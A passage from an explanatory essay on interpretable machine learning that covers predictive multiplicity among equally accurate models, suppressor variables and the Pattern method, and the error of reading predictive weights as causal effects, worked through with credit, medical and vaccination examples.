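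Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted several kinds of model to a FICO dataset with 23 features. The two transparent ones, a logistic regression and an additive model, got 73.1 and 73.8 per cent of test cases right, a gap well within the variation between test sets. The team then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling the share of their credit limits that borrowers had used raised the logistic regression's loss by 23 per cent but left the additive model's loss unchanged. The additive model may have got similar information from related features, but someone comparing the two models would still form opposite views of how much that share matters.

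Even models of the same form can disagree. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared algorithms for training generalized additive models (GAMs) in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* and found that equally accurate algorithms can produce different or even contradictory models. They also found that GAMs with very few features can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. They judged tree-based GAMs the most trustworthy. But someone looking at a single GAM's curves cannot tell which shapes come from the data and which come from the algorithm.

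### One applicant and four tied rules

Suppose a lender has records showing whether each of 1,000 past borrowers had high card balances and whether they had recently applied for credit many times.

| Borrowers with | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 140 |
| High balances only | 100 | 50 |
| Many applications only | 100 | 50 |
| Neither | 600 | 60 |

Four simple rules each get exactly 780 of these cases right.

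| Refuse anyone with | Good payers refused | Defaulters accepted | Total errors | What an applicant with both would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High balances | 110 | 110 | 220 | Balances |
| Many applications | 110 | 110 | 220 | Applications |
| Both | 60 | 160 | 220 | Either one |
| Either | 160 | 60 | 220 | Both |

All four rules refuse an applicant who has high balances and many recent applications. A lender using the first rule can truthfully tell her that her balances were the reason, whereas under the second rule her balances played no part in the refusal. Each reason is correct about the rule in use, but the data give no basis for choosing one rule over another. Two of the rules refuse an applicant who has high balances but not many recent applications, and the other two accept her. Researchers call such conflicting predictions from equally accurate models *predictive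 multiplicity*.

The lender might break part of the tie by considering which kind of error costs more. A default usually costs more than a lost customer, which would favour the last rule. If the lender instead requires models to match on both kinds of error, much like the definition that uses several measures, the first two rules remain tied, and those two give her entirely different reasons.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

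Breiman saw these ties as a warning to statisticians who fit one equation and treat it as a description of nature. He also thought that accurate prediction generally required complex models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts the warning but argues that the ties undermine Breiman's view of complexity, because if many different models predict well, some of them are likely to be interpretable.

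The theory behind this comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr. They assume that every good model in a complex class is close to some model in a simpler class inside it, and that a small change in a model changes its loss only slightly. If the Rashomon set of the complex class is big enough to contain several separate neighbourhoods, each must then contain at least one good simple model. To illustrate, they treat the simple models as a random draw from the complex ones. If 1 per cent of the complex models are good and the draw contains 500 models, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent. They call this example artificial, since simple models are not really a random draw.

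The argument depends heavily on its first assumption, that every good complex model has a simple neighbour. If that holds, the best complex model has one too, and that neighbour will be nearly as accurate however few other good models there are. A large Rashomon set mainly means that there are more simple models to choose from.

To test the theory in practice, Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated what fraction of all trees of a certain depth were good in each of 38 datasets, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Wherever the fraction was large, which here meant about one tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰, five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to random forests performed within about five points of one another. That supports the theory, although five points could matter a great deal to a bank. But the algorithms sometimes performed alike even when the estimated fraction was small, so an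 analyst who sees several methods tie can't be sure that the Rashomon set is large.

### Noisy outcomes

Rudin's argument depends on noise in the outcomes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise leads to simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's measured loss more variable.
2. A model that fits the training cases well is then more likely to do worse on new ones.
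3. An analyst who checks for this moves to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is good, so an even simpler good model may well exist.

The last step holds because each extra level of depth adds bad trees faster than good ones. In experiments with trees and linear models on 19 datasets, the fraction of good models fell as the models became more complex.

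The lender's four rules tie because of noise. Borrowers with only one of the two problems default exactly half the time. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 borrowers with only high balances had defaulted, and 10 of the 100 with only many applications. The first rule would then make 140 errors and the second 300, so the lender would have good reason to prefer the first. Less noise would also narrow the choice in the hospital example. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 4, a tolerance of 1 per cent would let each weight move only about 0.71 away from 1, so neither could be negative.

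Rudin, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the outcome without any noise. Rudin's usual example of a problem without noise is image recognition, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Breiman's comparison of single trees with random forests, which take a vote among many trees, partly fits this pattern. The forest cut the error from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent on a letter-recognition dataset, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent on diabetes data. Breast cancer data fit less well, because the forest cut the error there from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent. Rudin points out that Breiman built his trees with CART, which does not optimise the whole tree, so a better single tree may have existed.

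Noise also tends to make the good models' predictions differ more. Semenova, Chen and colleagues randomly flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets and listed all the good trees of limited size. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise, and in most of the datasets their predictions also differed more. The researchers say the evidence for this link is mostly experimental and lacks tight theoretical bounds.

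So Rudin and Breiman can both be right, often about the same dataset. Hoadley's scorecard supports Rudin, because an additive model matched a neural network. It also supports Breiman, because using nine fewer characteristics made no difference and nearly all the weights were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rudin agrees that analysts who could easily have reached other conclusions "do not necessarily know anything about the data generation process". How much this matters is still disputed, and depends on whether someone wants the model to predict or to explain the world.

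An analyst can have good reasons for choosing one tied model over another, so not every published model is arbitrary. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues recommend choosing for such reasons, for example to make a model fairer or to match expert knowledge. Fair, Isaac's engineers similarly forced scores to fall as certain kinds of late payment increased, and shrank or enlarged some weights to make up for known weaknesses in the data. These changes were probably sensible, but a borrower who reads the finished table can't tell which points came from the data and which from an engineer's judgement.

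### Listing all the good models

Researchers can now show some of the models that predict about as well as the best one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, presented TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every good sparse tree. It scores each tree by its error plus a penalty for every end point, so an extra branch improves the score only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty. The algorithm finds the lowest score, adds the tolerance to set a limit, and then looks for every tree within that limit. There are too many trees to check one at a time, so the algorithm works out the lowest score that a partly built tree could still reach and drops the tree if that score is above the limit. This doesn't remove any tree that would have qualified.

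An older way to collect alternatives is to refit a model on many resampled versions of the data. Xin, Zhong and colleagues found that this works badly because the methods they compared often produced duplicate trees, and most of the trees were not in the Rashomon set.

For the COMPAS data on reoffending, TreeFARMS produced a list of the 1,365 best sparse trees. A computer can quickly check whether any of them avoids a particular feature or meets a fairness requirement, so nobody has to study them all. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) produces such a list for rule lists up to a chosen length, and related methods exist for sparse GAMs and point scores. For larger model classes, researchers generally can't compute a complete list, so they use a sample of good models.

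Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's *model class reliance* measures how much the good models rely on a feature, as a range from the lowest reliance in the set to the highest. In the lender's case, the range for each feature starts at zero because one of the four rules ignores it. But no good rule ignores both features. Accepting everyone would result in 300 errors, an error rate eight percentage points higher than that of the four tied rules. The lender can conclude that it needs at least one of the two features, but not which one.

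This range is itself unstable from one resampled dataset to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly, Katta and colleagues deal with this by combining resampling with the full set of good models:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size by picking cases at random from the original, with repeats allowed.
2. Find all the good models for the new dataset.
3. Measure how important the feature is in each of them.
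4. Record the share of models in which its importance is at or below each possible value.
5. Repeat this many times and average the shares.

Suppose three resampled datasets have 4, 2 and 100 good models, and a feature matters in 2, 2 and 25 of them. The shares are 50, 100 and 25 per cent, and their average is 58 per cent. Pooling all 106 models would have given 27 per cent, because 100 of them come from the third dataset. The full result is a distribution, which shows how important the feature typically is and how much its importance varies among good models.

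Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report that this distribution is much more stable than other measures of importance. It still depends on the class of models and the tolerance. Within each dataset, every good model counts equally, so a rule that can be written as many slightly different trees may count many times. Rudin also uses the distribution to investigate causes, which is a different task from prediction.

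### What a single model can establish

Most readers will see only one of the competing models, but they can still safely conclude that its features are enough to reach its accuracy on that data. For the FICO data, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues show a tree with seven end points that gets about 72 per cent of cases right. A tree of that size has six splits, so it uses at most six of the 23 features, and the other 17 aren't needed to reach 72 per cent. But those six may not be necessary either, and the rest may still be informative. A GAM with 11 features is just as accurate, and it adds up separate effects, whereas the tree relies on combinations of features.

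The lender's reason for refusing the applicant describes only the lender's rule. She would learn more by asking whether any equally accurate model would have accepted her. A lender with a list of the equally accurate models could tell her.

Models that predict equally well today may also stop doing so when conditions change. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model and a flexible model that adds a curved pattern to the same linear part. Suppose both move to a new hospital where the linear part still holds but the curved pattern has only a fraction a of its old strength. If the features are distributed as before, the flexible model's extra error is proportional to (1 − a)² and the linear model's to a². The linear model therefore predicts better when less than half of the pattern carries over. Nobody can learn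 a from the first hospital's data alone, however many patients they set aside for testing.

The simpler of two models isn't always safer, because a model that includes a stable pattern has an advantage over one that leaves it out. Hoadley tested two scorecards on data from one, two and three years after his original sample, and the one with 27 characteristics beat a more traditional one with fewer characteristics every time.

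## Weights on features that say nothing about the outcome

A weight can mislead even when unlimited data determine a single best model. This happens with a *suppressor variable*, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

The simplest case comes from brain recording, in Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor picks up the signal s that researchers want to predict, mixed with a disturbance d such as the patient's heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

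x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best prediction is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. If s and d vary independently, no other weights do as well. The second sensor doesn't detect the signal, and a model with x₂ alone would do no better than guessing. But someone who read the weights in the usual way would conclude that both sensors detect the signal, equally strongly and in opposite directions.

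A suppressor differs from a *confounder*, which causes both a feature and the outcome and is therefore associated with the outcome. The heartbeat and the signal are unrelated, but both affect x₁.

### An uninformative feature with an equal weight

Cancellation is usually only partial. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a case where the outcome y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the features are

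x₁ = y + h₁

x₂ = h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best possible classifier predicts +1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, with

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c × s₁/s₂)²)

The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c × s₁/s₂ is 1.01. The weights are then 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature gets as much weight as the informative one.

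The weight on x₂ is useful because x₂ helps to estimate the noise in x₁. The best estimate of that noise is 1.01 times x₂, and subtracting it from x₁ cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29. Using both features raises the classifier's accuracy to 97 per cent, from 87 per cent with x₁ alone.

Comparing the sizes of the weights is a little unfair, because they depend on the features' units. If both features are standardised, the weight of x₂ is only 53 per cent of that of x₁. When a linear model has two standardised features and one is uncorrelated with the outcome, the ratio of their weights always equals the correlation between the features, so the uninformative feature can never get the larger weight. The 2013 paper gives a more striking example, in which an uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, but standardising reduces that to 43 per cent. Still, a feature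 with half the weight of the main predictor looks important to most readers. The usual check for multicollinearity wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a correlation of 0.53 gives a variance inflation factor of only 1.4.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical illustration. A disease is related to blood pressure but equally common at every age. However, normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model has to adjust for it. Suppose that healthy people have an average pressure of 100 + 0.5 × age and that the disease adds 20. A sensible score is then

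pressure − 0.5 × age

with a cut-off of 110, halfway between the healthy average of 100 and the average of 120 for people with the disease. A reading of 130 gives a 30-year-old a score of 115, which is above the cut-off, and a 70-year-old a score of 95, which is well below it. This is sound medicine, because 130 is high for the first patient and slightly low for the second. But someone who sees only the equation could easily take the negative weight to mean that the disease becomes rarer with age.

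### The statistical association property

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) distinguish two senses in which a feature can be important. It can influence the model's output, which in a linear model means that its weight isn't zero. It can also be statistically associated with the outcome, so that knowing this feature alone would change the probabilities of the outcome. Age in the blood pressure score is important only in the first sense.

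The group used this to develop a test for measures of importance. A measure has the *statistical association property* if it gives significant importance to a feature only when the feature is associated with the outcome. The usual reading of weights fails the test, because the weight on age is significant even though age has no association with the disease.

The 2026 paper argues that most of the reasons people have for looking inside a model presuppose this property:

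- A doctor who wants to check a model against medical knowledge looks for features that make no sense. If she knows that the disease is equally common at all ages, she may reject a good model because it contains age.
- A researcher looking for new causes of a disease may spend years following up a suppressor.
- Someone choosing an intervention wants to change the outcome. Changing a suppressor can change the model's output, but in these examples it leaves the outcome as it was.

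### Why simplicity does not help

The concern about suppressors began with interpreting simple models, and later work extended it to post-hoc explanations. For a linear model, several popular explanation methods return the weights, so they also give importance to suppressors. Scrambling a feature and measuring how much worse the predictions get has the same problem, because the model predicts worse when it can no longer use a suppressor to subtract noise.

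In April 2026 Haufe and colleagues used the same argument against the defenders of transparent models. They say that linear models, GAMs and sparse models share this limit with post-hoc explanations, and that nobody can interpret trained models unambiguously, "no matter how simple their structure", without knowing how the data arose. They also mention decision trees, but the demonstrations they cite concern linear models and GAMs. A tree could have the same problem if, for example, it split first on the patient's age and then applied a higher blood pressure limit to older patients, which would put an uninformative feature at the top.

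Sparse models can still include suppressors, because a penalty on extra features removes only those that contribute too little to the predictions. In the classification example, removing x₂ would raise the error rate from about 3 to 13 per cent. Haufe and colleagues do acknowledge one advantage of sparse models, that they leave fewer features to investigate.

A 2013 simulation shows the effect of penalties on a grid of 64 channels. The signal appeared in two corners of the grid, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in one of those corners and in a third. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to 100 such datasets and compared the weights with the true map of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 with no penalty, 0.65 with the lasso and 0.76 with a ridge-type penalty. All three versions put large weights on the corner that contained only the disturbance, and these weights were stable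 enough across datasets to pass a significance test. The remedies for unstable weights are therefore not enough here, and a small standard error can make a reader more confident in the wrong conclusion.

It is less clear how often uninformative features get high weights in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain at rest and added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes, so that they knew which electrodes were informative while the noise kept its natural correlations. They varied the strength of the signal and the number of electrodes that carried it, and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Uninformative electrodes got high weights only when the signal was weak, and in most settings they were unlikely to be among the ten highest-ranked.

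The two-feature example behaves similarly. If the signal in x₁ were three times as strong, the standardised weight of x₂ would fall from 53 to 23 per cent of x₁'s, since less of the variation in x₁ would be noise. So suppressors are probably a smaller problem where one or two features predict very well. But the recordings came from a single patient, and weak signals are common in real brain data. Most outcomes people use transparent models for, such as default and rearrest, are also hard to predict. I expect suppressors to matter more there, though these simulations can't show how much.

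### An ambiguous weight on a protected characteristic

The ambiguity matters most in an audit. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a test and the applicant's sex, and the best model, leaving noise aside, is

predicted performance = test score − 6 × (1 if the applicant is a man)

An auditor who reads this equation sees a penalty for being a man. But two quite different situations would produce it.

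| Averages (men / women) | The test favours men | The test is fair, but men perform worse |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 66 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| Job performance | 60 / 60 | 54 / 60 |
| Prediction | 60 / 60 | 54 / 60 |
| Prediction with sex deleted | 66 / 60 | 60 / 60 |

In the first situation, sex is a suppressor. Men and women do the job equally well, but men score six points higher on the test, and the model subtracts those points. If the auditor deleted the term for sex, men would get a six-point advantage. In the second situation, sex carries information about performance, and the model uses it to predict lower performance for men.

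In both situations, changing the recorded sex on an application changes the prediction by six points, so the model uses sex in the ordinary sense of the word. Whether an employer may lawfully use sex this way, even to correct a biased test, is a separate question. Haufe and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a high importance for a protected characteristic doesn't necessarily mean that the model "uses" it. But they are right on their main point, that an auditor can't tell from the weight alone which group benefits from it. The auditor can find out by comparing the average predictions for men and women, which requires data on applicants as well as the equation.

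### Two kinds of association

A defender of transparent models can reply that nothing is wrong with these weights. The weight on age is an accurate description of what the model computes, and age is informative for anyone who already knows the patient's blood pressure. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) uses the standard terms for this distinction. A feature has an *unconditional* (or marginal) association with the outcome if it helps to predict the outcome by itself, and a *conditional* association if it helps once certain other features are known. Neither implies the other, and according to the guide, people who build predictive models are often interested in the conditional kind.

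An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows how far apart the two can be. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × (1 if diabetic) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What people ate has no connection with whether they have diabetes. From these assumptions one can work out the exact log-odds:

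log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates

This is a logistic regression, so a hospital with unlimited data would get exactly these weights. A patient with a glucose reading of 130 has a 57 per cent chance of diabetes if they ate 50 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, but only a 5 per cent chance if they ate 70 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the high reading and makes diabetes a less likely cause.

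The weight of −0.16 means that, among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. The defender is right that this weight is correct, but the critics are right that many people will take it to mean that patients who ate more are less likely to have diabetes overall, which is false. The −6 for being female in the sleep apnea score can be read in the same two ways, and the table of points doesn't show whether both readings are true.

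Which association matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A clinic deciding whether to keep asking about breakfast needs the conditional association, because its predictions would get worse without that question. A public health researcher who wants to know which people have diabetes more often needs the unconditional one.

The three purposes depend less clearly on the statistical association property than the 2026 paper suggests. A doctor may know that a blood pressure of 130 is normal at age 70 but high at age 30. She can check the weight on age against that knowledge, if she realises that this is the right comparison.

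Discovery poses an even harder problem for the property, because some features are informative only in combination. Suppose two features are each −1 or +1 at random and the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe use a similar product to argue that looking at one feature at a time is insufficient. (They code the features as 0 and 1, which doesn't quite work because each feature then carries some information by itself.) A geneticist searching for an interaction between two genes could miss it by insisting that each gene be associated with the disease on its own.

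Even for interventions, a feature can matter without having an unconditional association with the outcome. If a drug halves a 20 per cent risk of death and doctors give it only to patients at that risk, while everyone else has a risk of 10 per cent, the drug will show no association with death. Such exact cancellation is rare, so the lack of an association is a useful warning, even though an association isn't required for every purpose. If a feature has a large weight and no association with the outcome, the reader should find out what it does in the model before drawing any conclusion about the world.

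### The Pattern method

To find such features, Haufe and colleagues proposed a simple conversion in 2013. A predictive model runs from the features to the outcome. Their *Pattern* method runs the other way and measures how each feature changes as the model's output ŷ rises:

pattern of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relation. Var is the variance. In the heartbeat example, ŷ equals the signal s. The first sensor rises one for one with s, so its pattern is 1, and the second sensor's pattern is 0. In the classification example, the covariances with the output are 0.91 and 0. In the blood pressure example, subtracting 0.5 × age leaves a score that no longer varies with age, so the pattern for age is also 0.

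The conversion also helps with the correlated blood markers from the hospital example. The model fitted to one sample gave them weights of 2.4 and −0.4, but their covariances with its output are 2.00 and 1.98. In the 64-channel simulation, the patterns correlated with the true map at 0.96 or higher, whichever penalty the researchers used. Brain researchers now use the conversion routinely. For example, *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, a study of how the brain perceives ambiguous movement, applies it to find where the information in its recordings came from.

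The pattern is easy to interpret in an audit when the feature is a group coded as 0 or 1, because it is then proportional to the difference between the groups' average predictions. In the hiring example, the pattern would be zero when the test favours men and negative when men perform worse.

With ordinary least squares, each feature's covariance with the model's output equals its covariance with the outcome, so anyone could calculate this pattern one feature at a time without training a model. The method's main limitation is that the pattern describes the data, so a reader who wants to know how the model treats a particular applicant still needs the weights. Printing both side by side would be more useful than printing either alone, because a large weight next to a pattern value of zero marks a suppressor.

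Several assumptions limit what a pattern of zero, or a high one, can show:

- The covariance only detects linear trends. A feature that is dangerous when it is either very high or very low can get a pattern of zero.
- The model has to remove the disturbance properly. If a penalty shrank the weight on the second sensor from −1 to −0.5, half the heartbeat would remain in the output and the second sensor would get a positive pattern.
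- A feature can get a high pattern merely because it moves together with an informative one. Dense lung tissue in the Covid scans would get one, although it added almost nothing once the volume of hazy tissue was known.
- Features that matter only in combination get a pattern of zero, like the two in the product example.

### PatternGAM

In a GAM, a suppressor shows up as a curve. The blood pressure model would have a falling curve for age, which a doctor might find even more persuasive than a negative weight. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Pattern method to GAMs. The adapted method, *PatternGAM*, replaces each feature in the Pattern formula with the height of its curve, and the predicted probability with the sum that the GAM calculates before converting it to a probability.

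Because the raw curves can have any scale, these numbers are hard to compare. PatternGAM therefore takes each curve out of the model and refits it alone:

new curve = b × old curve + d

Fitting a logistic regression with that curve as its only input sets b and d. For a pure suppressor, b is close to zero and the new curve is nearly flat. If the feature's relationship with the outcome on its own runs in the opposite direction from its relationship in the model, b is negative, which flips the curve.

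Clark and colleagues report that the method finds informative features better than popular alternatives on artificial images designed for such tests. They also apply it to the COMPAS data and to hospital records used to predict death. In slides of the same title, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show three kinds of feature from the hospital records. One was not informative about death but still had a curve in the model, which makes it a suppressor in the strict sense. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. They call this a negative suppressor, which is a wider use of the term. A third predicted death by itself but was hardly used in the model, and they label it an indirect cause. That label is stronger than the evidence, because a feature that only duplicates another would look the same.

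PatternGAM can only stretch, flatten or flip the curves it starts with. If the GAM found a U-shaped curve and the feature's own relation to the outcome is a straight line, no choice of b will recover the line. The refitted curves also keep anything arbitrary in the originals, including the curves that cancel each other out when features are closely related.

Haufe no longer considers it sufficient to examine one feature at a time. Martin and Haufe want to account for the other features without the false associations that come from holding them fixed, which they argue requires knowing which features affect which. Their method, cc-Shapley, calculates how informative a feature would be about the outcome if someone set the other features to chosen values instead of observing them. In the breakfast example, it gives carbohydrates no importance. In a diabetes dataset described in the 2026 slides,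 a standard importance score made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. However, the researchers had to supply the causal relations themselves, and a mistake in those would carry over into the result.

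## Reading predictive weights as causal effects

Even a feature that carries real information about the outcome may be useless to someone who wants to change the outcome. In the invented loan model, each late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. People put a weight like this into words in two ways:

- Among applicants with the same income, those with one more late payment have higher odds of default.
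- If an applicant made one more late payment, her odds of default would rise.

The first statement compares different applicants as the lender finds them. The second is about what would happen to one applicant if something about her changed. With Y for the outcome, X for the feature and Z for the other features in the model, the comparison between applicants is

E[Y | X = x + 1, Z = z] − E[Y | X = x, Z = z]

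and the average result of changing the feature is

E[Y | do(X = x + 1)] − E[Y | do(X = x)]

E stands for an average, and *do* means that someone sets the feature to that value. Past cases are direct evidence only for the comparison. The result of changing the feature is its *causal effect*, which can be larger or smaller than the difference found by the comparison, zero, or of the opposite sign. A late payment may bring a fee that makes the next bill harder to pay, but mostly it is a sign that money is already short. An applicant who sets up automatic payments may have fewer late payments afterwards without having any more money.

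### Confounding, mediation and selection by treatment

*Confounding* occurs when the feature and the outcome have a common cause. Older children have bigger feet and read better, so a model that predicts reading ability from shoe size alone gives shoe size a positive weight, even though bigger shoes would not help anyone read. If the model also included age, the weight on shoe size would fall to about zero.

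*Mediation* means that a feature affects the outcome through another variable. Suppose each weekly hour of exercise lowers blood pressure by 2 points, each point of blood pressure adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a heart attack, and exercise has no other effect on the heart. In a model with both features, exercise gets a weight of zero because it adds no predictive information beyond blood pressure. Yet an extra weekly hour would cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for ranking features by their causal effects, includes a simulated case of mediation in which the upstream feature had low importance for prediction, although changing it would have had a large effect on the outcome.

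*Selection by treatment* happens when people respond to a feature in a way that changes the outcome. If a school gives intensive tutoring to everyone who fails the autumn maths test, and the tutoring works, those pupils may do better in summer than pupils who barely passed. A model trained on the results would give failing in autumn a positive weight. Its predictions would be right as long as the school kept up the tutoring.

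### Does the flu vaccine raise the risk of flu?

Lipton remarks that the weight on flu vaccination can change sign, which is easy to check with numbers. Suppose a town has 200 old people and 800 young ones. Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both groups, but old people start with a much higher risk and are far more likely to get the vaccine.

| Group | People | Flu cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
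| Old, vaccinated | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| Old, unvaccinated | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Young, vaccinated | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Young, unvaccinated | 640 | 32 | 5% |
| All vaccinated | 320 | 36 | 11.3% |
| All unvaccinated | 680 | 48 | 7.1% |

A logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +0.51. Adding age group changes that weight to −0.90. Half the vaccinated people are old, compared with 6 per cent of the unvaccinated, so when age is left out, the vaccination weight also reflects the effect of age.

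The model without age still gives correct forecasts when all we know about a person is whether they have had the vaccine. But it misleads a health official who uses it to decide whether to run a vaccination campaign. The town could expect 120 cases if nobody had the vaccine (80 among the old and 40 among the young) and 60 if everybody had it.

Those two figures assume that, within each age group, vaccinated people would otherwise have had the same risk as unvaccinated people. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also mentions infancy and immunodeficiency as features that could affect the sign. If doctors mainly vaccinated young people with weak immune systems, even the weight of −0.90 would understate the benefit. But adding features doesn't always help. If the vaccine works by raising antibody levels, a model that included those levels would give vaccination a weight near zero, and a reader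 might conclude that the vaccine does nothing.

### The Table 2 fallacy

If age group is the only confounder, the weight on vaccination in the model with both features measures the vaccine's effect. The weight on age in that model has a different kind of meaning, because it compares old and young people with the same vaccination status. In that comparison, the old have about eight times the risk (40 against 5 per cent for the unvaccinated). Across the whole town, they have only about five times the risk (24 against 4.5 per cent), because being old also leads people to get the vaccine.

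Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this problem in *The Table 2 Fallacy*. In a typical medical paper, Table 1 describes the participants and Table 2 lists the weights from one regression, for the factor under study and everything the researchers adjusted for. Readers tend to interpret every row the same way. One paper that Westreich and Greenland cite studied whether violence at work leads people to take psychiatric drugs, and listed figures for sex, age, education and income in the same table as the one for violence.

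Their own example asks whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. They assume that age and smoking both make HIV infection more likely, that age affects smoking, and that all three affect stroke. The model is

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

The weight β₁ is the *total effect* of HIV on the risk of stroke. But β₂ is only a *direct effect* of smoking, because the model holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out the harm smoking does by making HIV more likely. Similarly, β₃ leaves out any effect ageing has through smoking and HIV.

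If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, β₂ and β₃, the coefficients for smoking and age, do not measure causal effects of any kind. Suppose the factor is stress, and that contributions to stroke risk simply add up in percentage points. HIV adds 5 points, smoking a pack a day adds 3, and each decade of age adds 2. Smoking a pack a day also raises the chance of HIV by 10 points. Each decade of age adds a fifth of a pack to daily smoking and, through routes other than smoking, 4 points to the chance of HIV. One standard deviation of stress adds half a pack to daily smoking and 2 points to stroke risk, and stress accounts for half of the variation in smoking among people of the same age.

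| Feature | Total effect | Weight if stress plays no part | Weight if stress matters but nobody measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Smoking, per daily pack | 3.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Age, per decade | 2.9 | 2 | 1.6 |

The weight on smoking rises to 5 because smokers are more stressed. The weight on age falls because age and stress both lead people to smoke. Among people who smoke the same amount, the older ones therefore tend to be less stressed, and the model attributes their lower risk to age. Smoking is a *collider* here, a common effect of two causes. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes even if they are otherwise unrelated. The weight on HIV stays correct because stress affects HIV only through smoking.

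Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the effect under study or fitting a separate model for each effect. A model for the total effect of smoking should leave out HIV, and one for the total effect of age should leave out both HIV and smoking. In the example, a model with age alone gives 2.9 for age whether or not stress matters. A model with smoking and age gives 3.5 for smoking if stress plays no part, but 5.5 if it does. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model can't estimate all these effects because it adjusts every feature for the same set of other features, and the right set differs from one feature to the next. A 2025 primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, says the weights on adjustment features aren't worth reporting.

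A transparent predictive model usually gives readers less basis for causal conclusions than the HIV study does. Nobody chose its features to isolate the effect of any one of them, so readers have no particular reason to interpret even one row as a causal effect. Tennant's (2020) talk *Table 2 Fallacy*, which links the problem to the spread of algorithms, is subtitled "why interpretation needs more than transparency".

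Causal readings are sometimes justified, though. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the average curve relating a feature to a model's predictions shows the feature's average causal effect if the model predicts well and the remaining features are a valid adjustment set. Roughly, this means they block every path by which a common cause could link the feature to the outcome, and include nothing that the feature affects. For a GAM, this average curve has the same shape as the curve plotted for the feature.

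None of these conditions requires the model to be readable. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) reports experiments in which several types of predictive model estimated causal effects as accurately as specialised methods when the necessary conditions held. A complex model may even do better than a simple one, because it can adjust for age or smoking more accurately than a straight line can. Westreich and Greenland worry that researchers who want simple numbers for a table will avoid complex models.

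### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case in this debate comes from a mid-1990s project to reduce the cost of health care, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers trained models on records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

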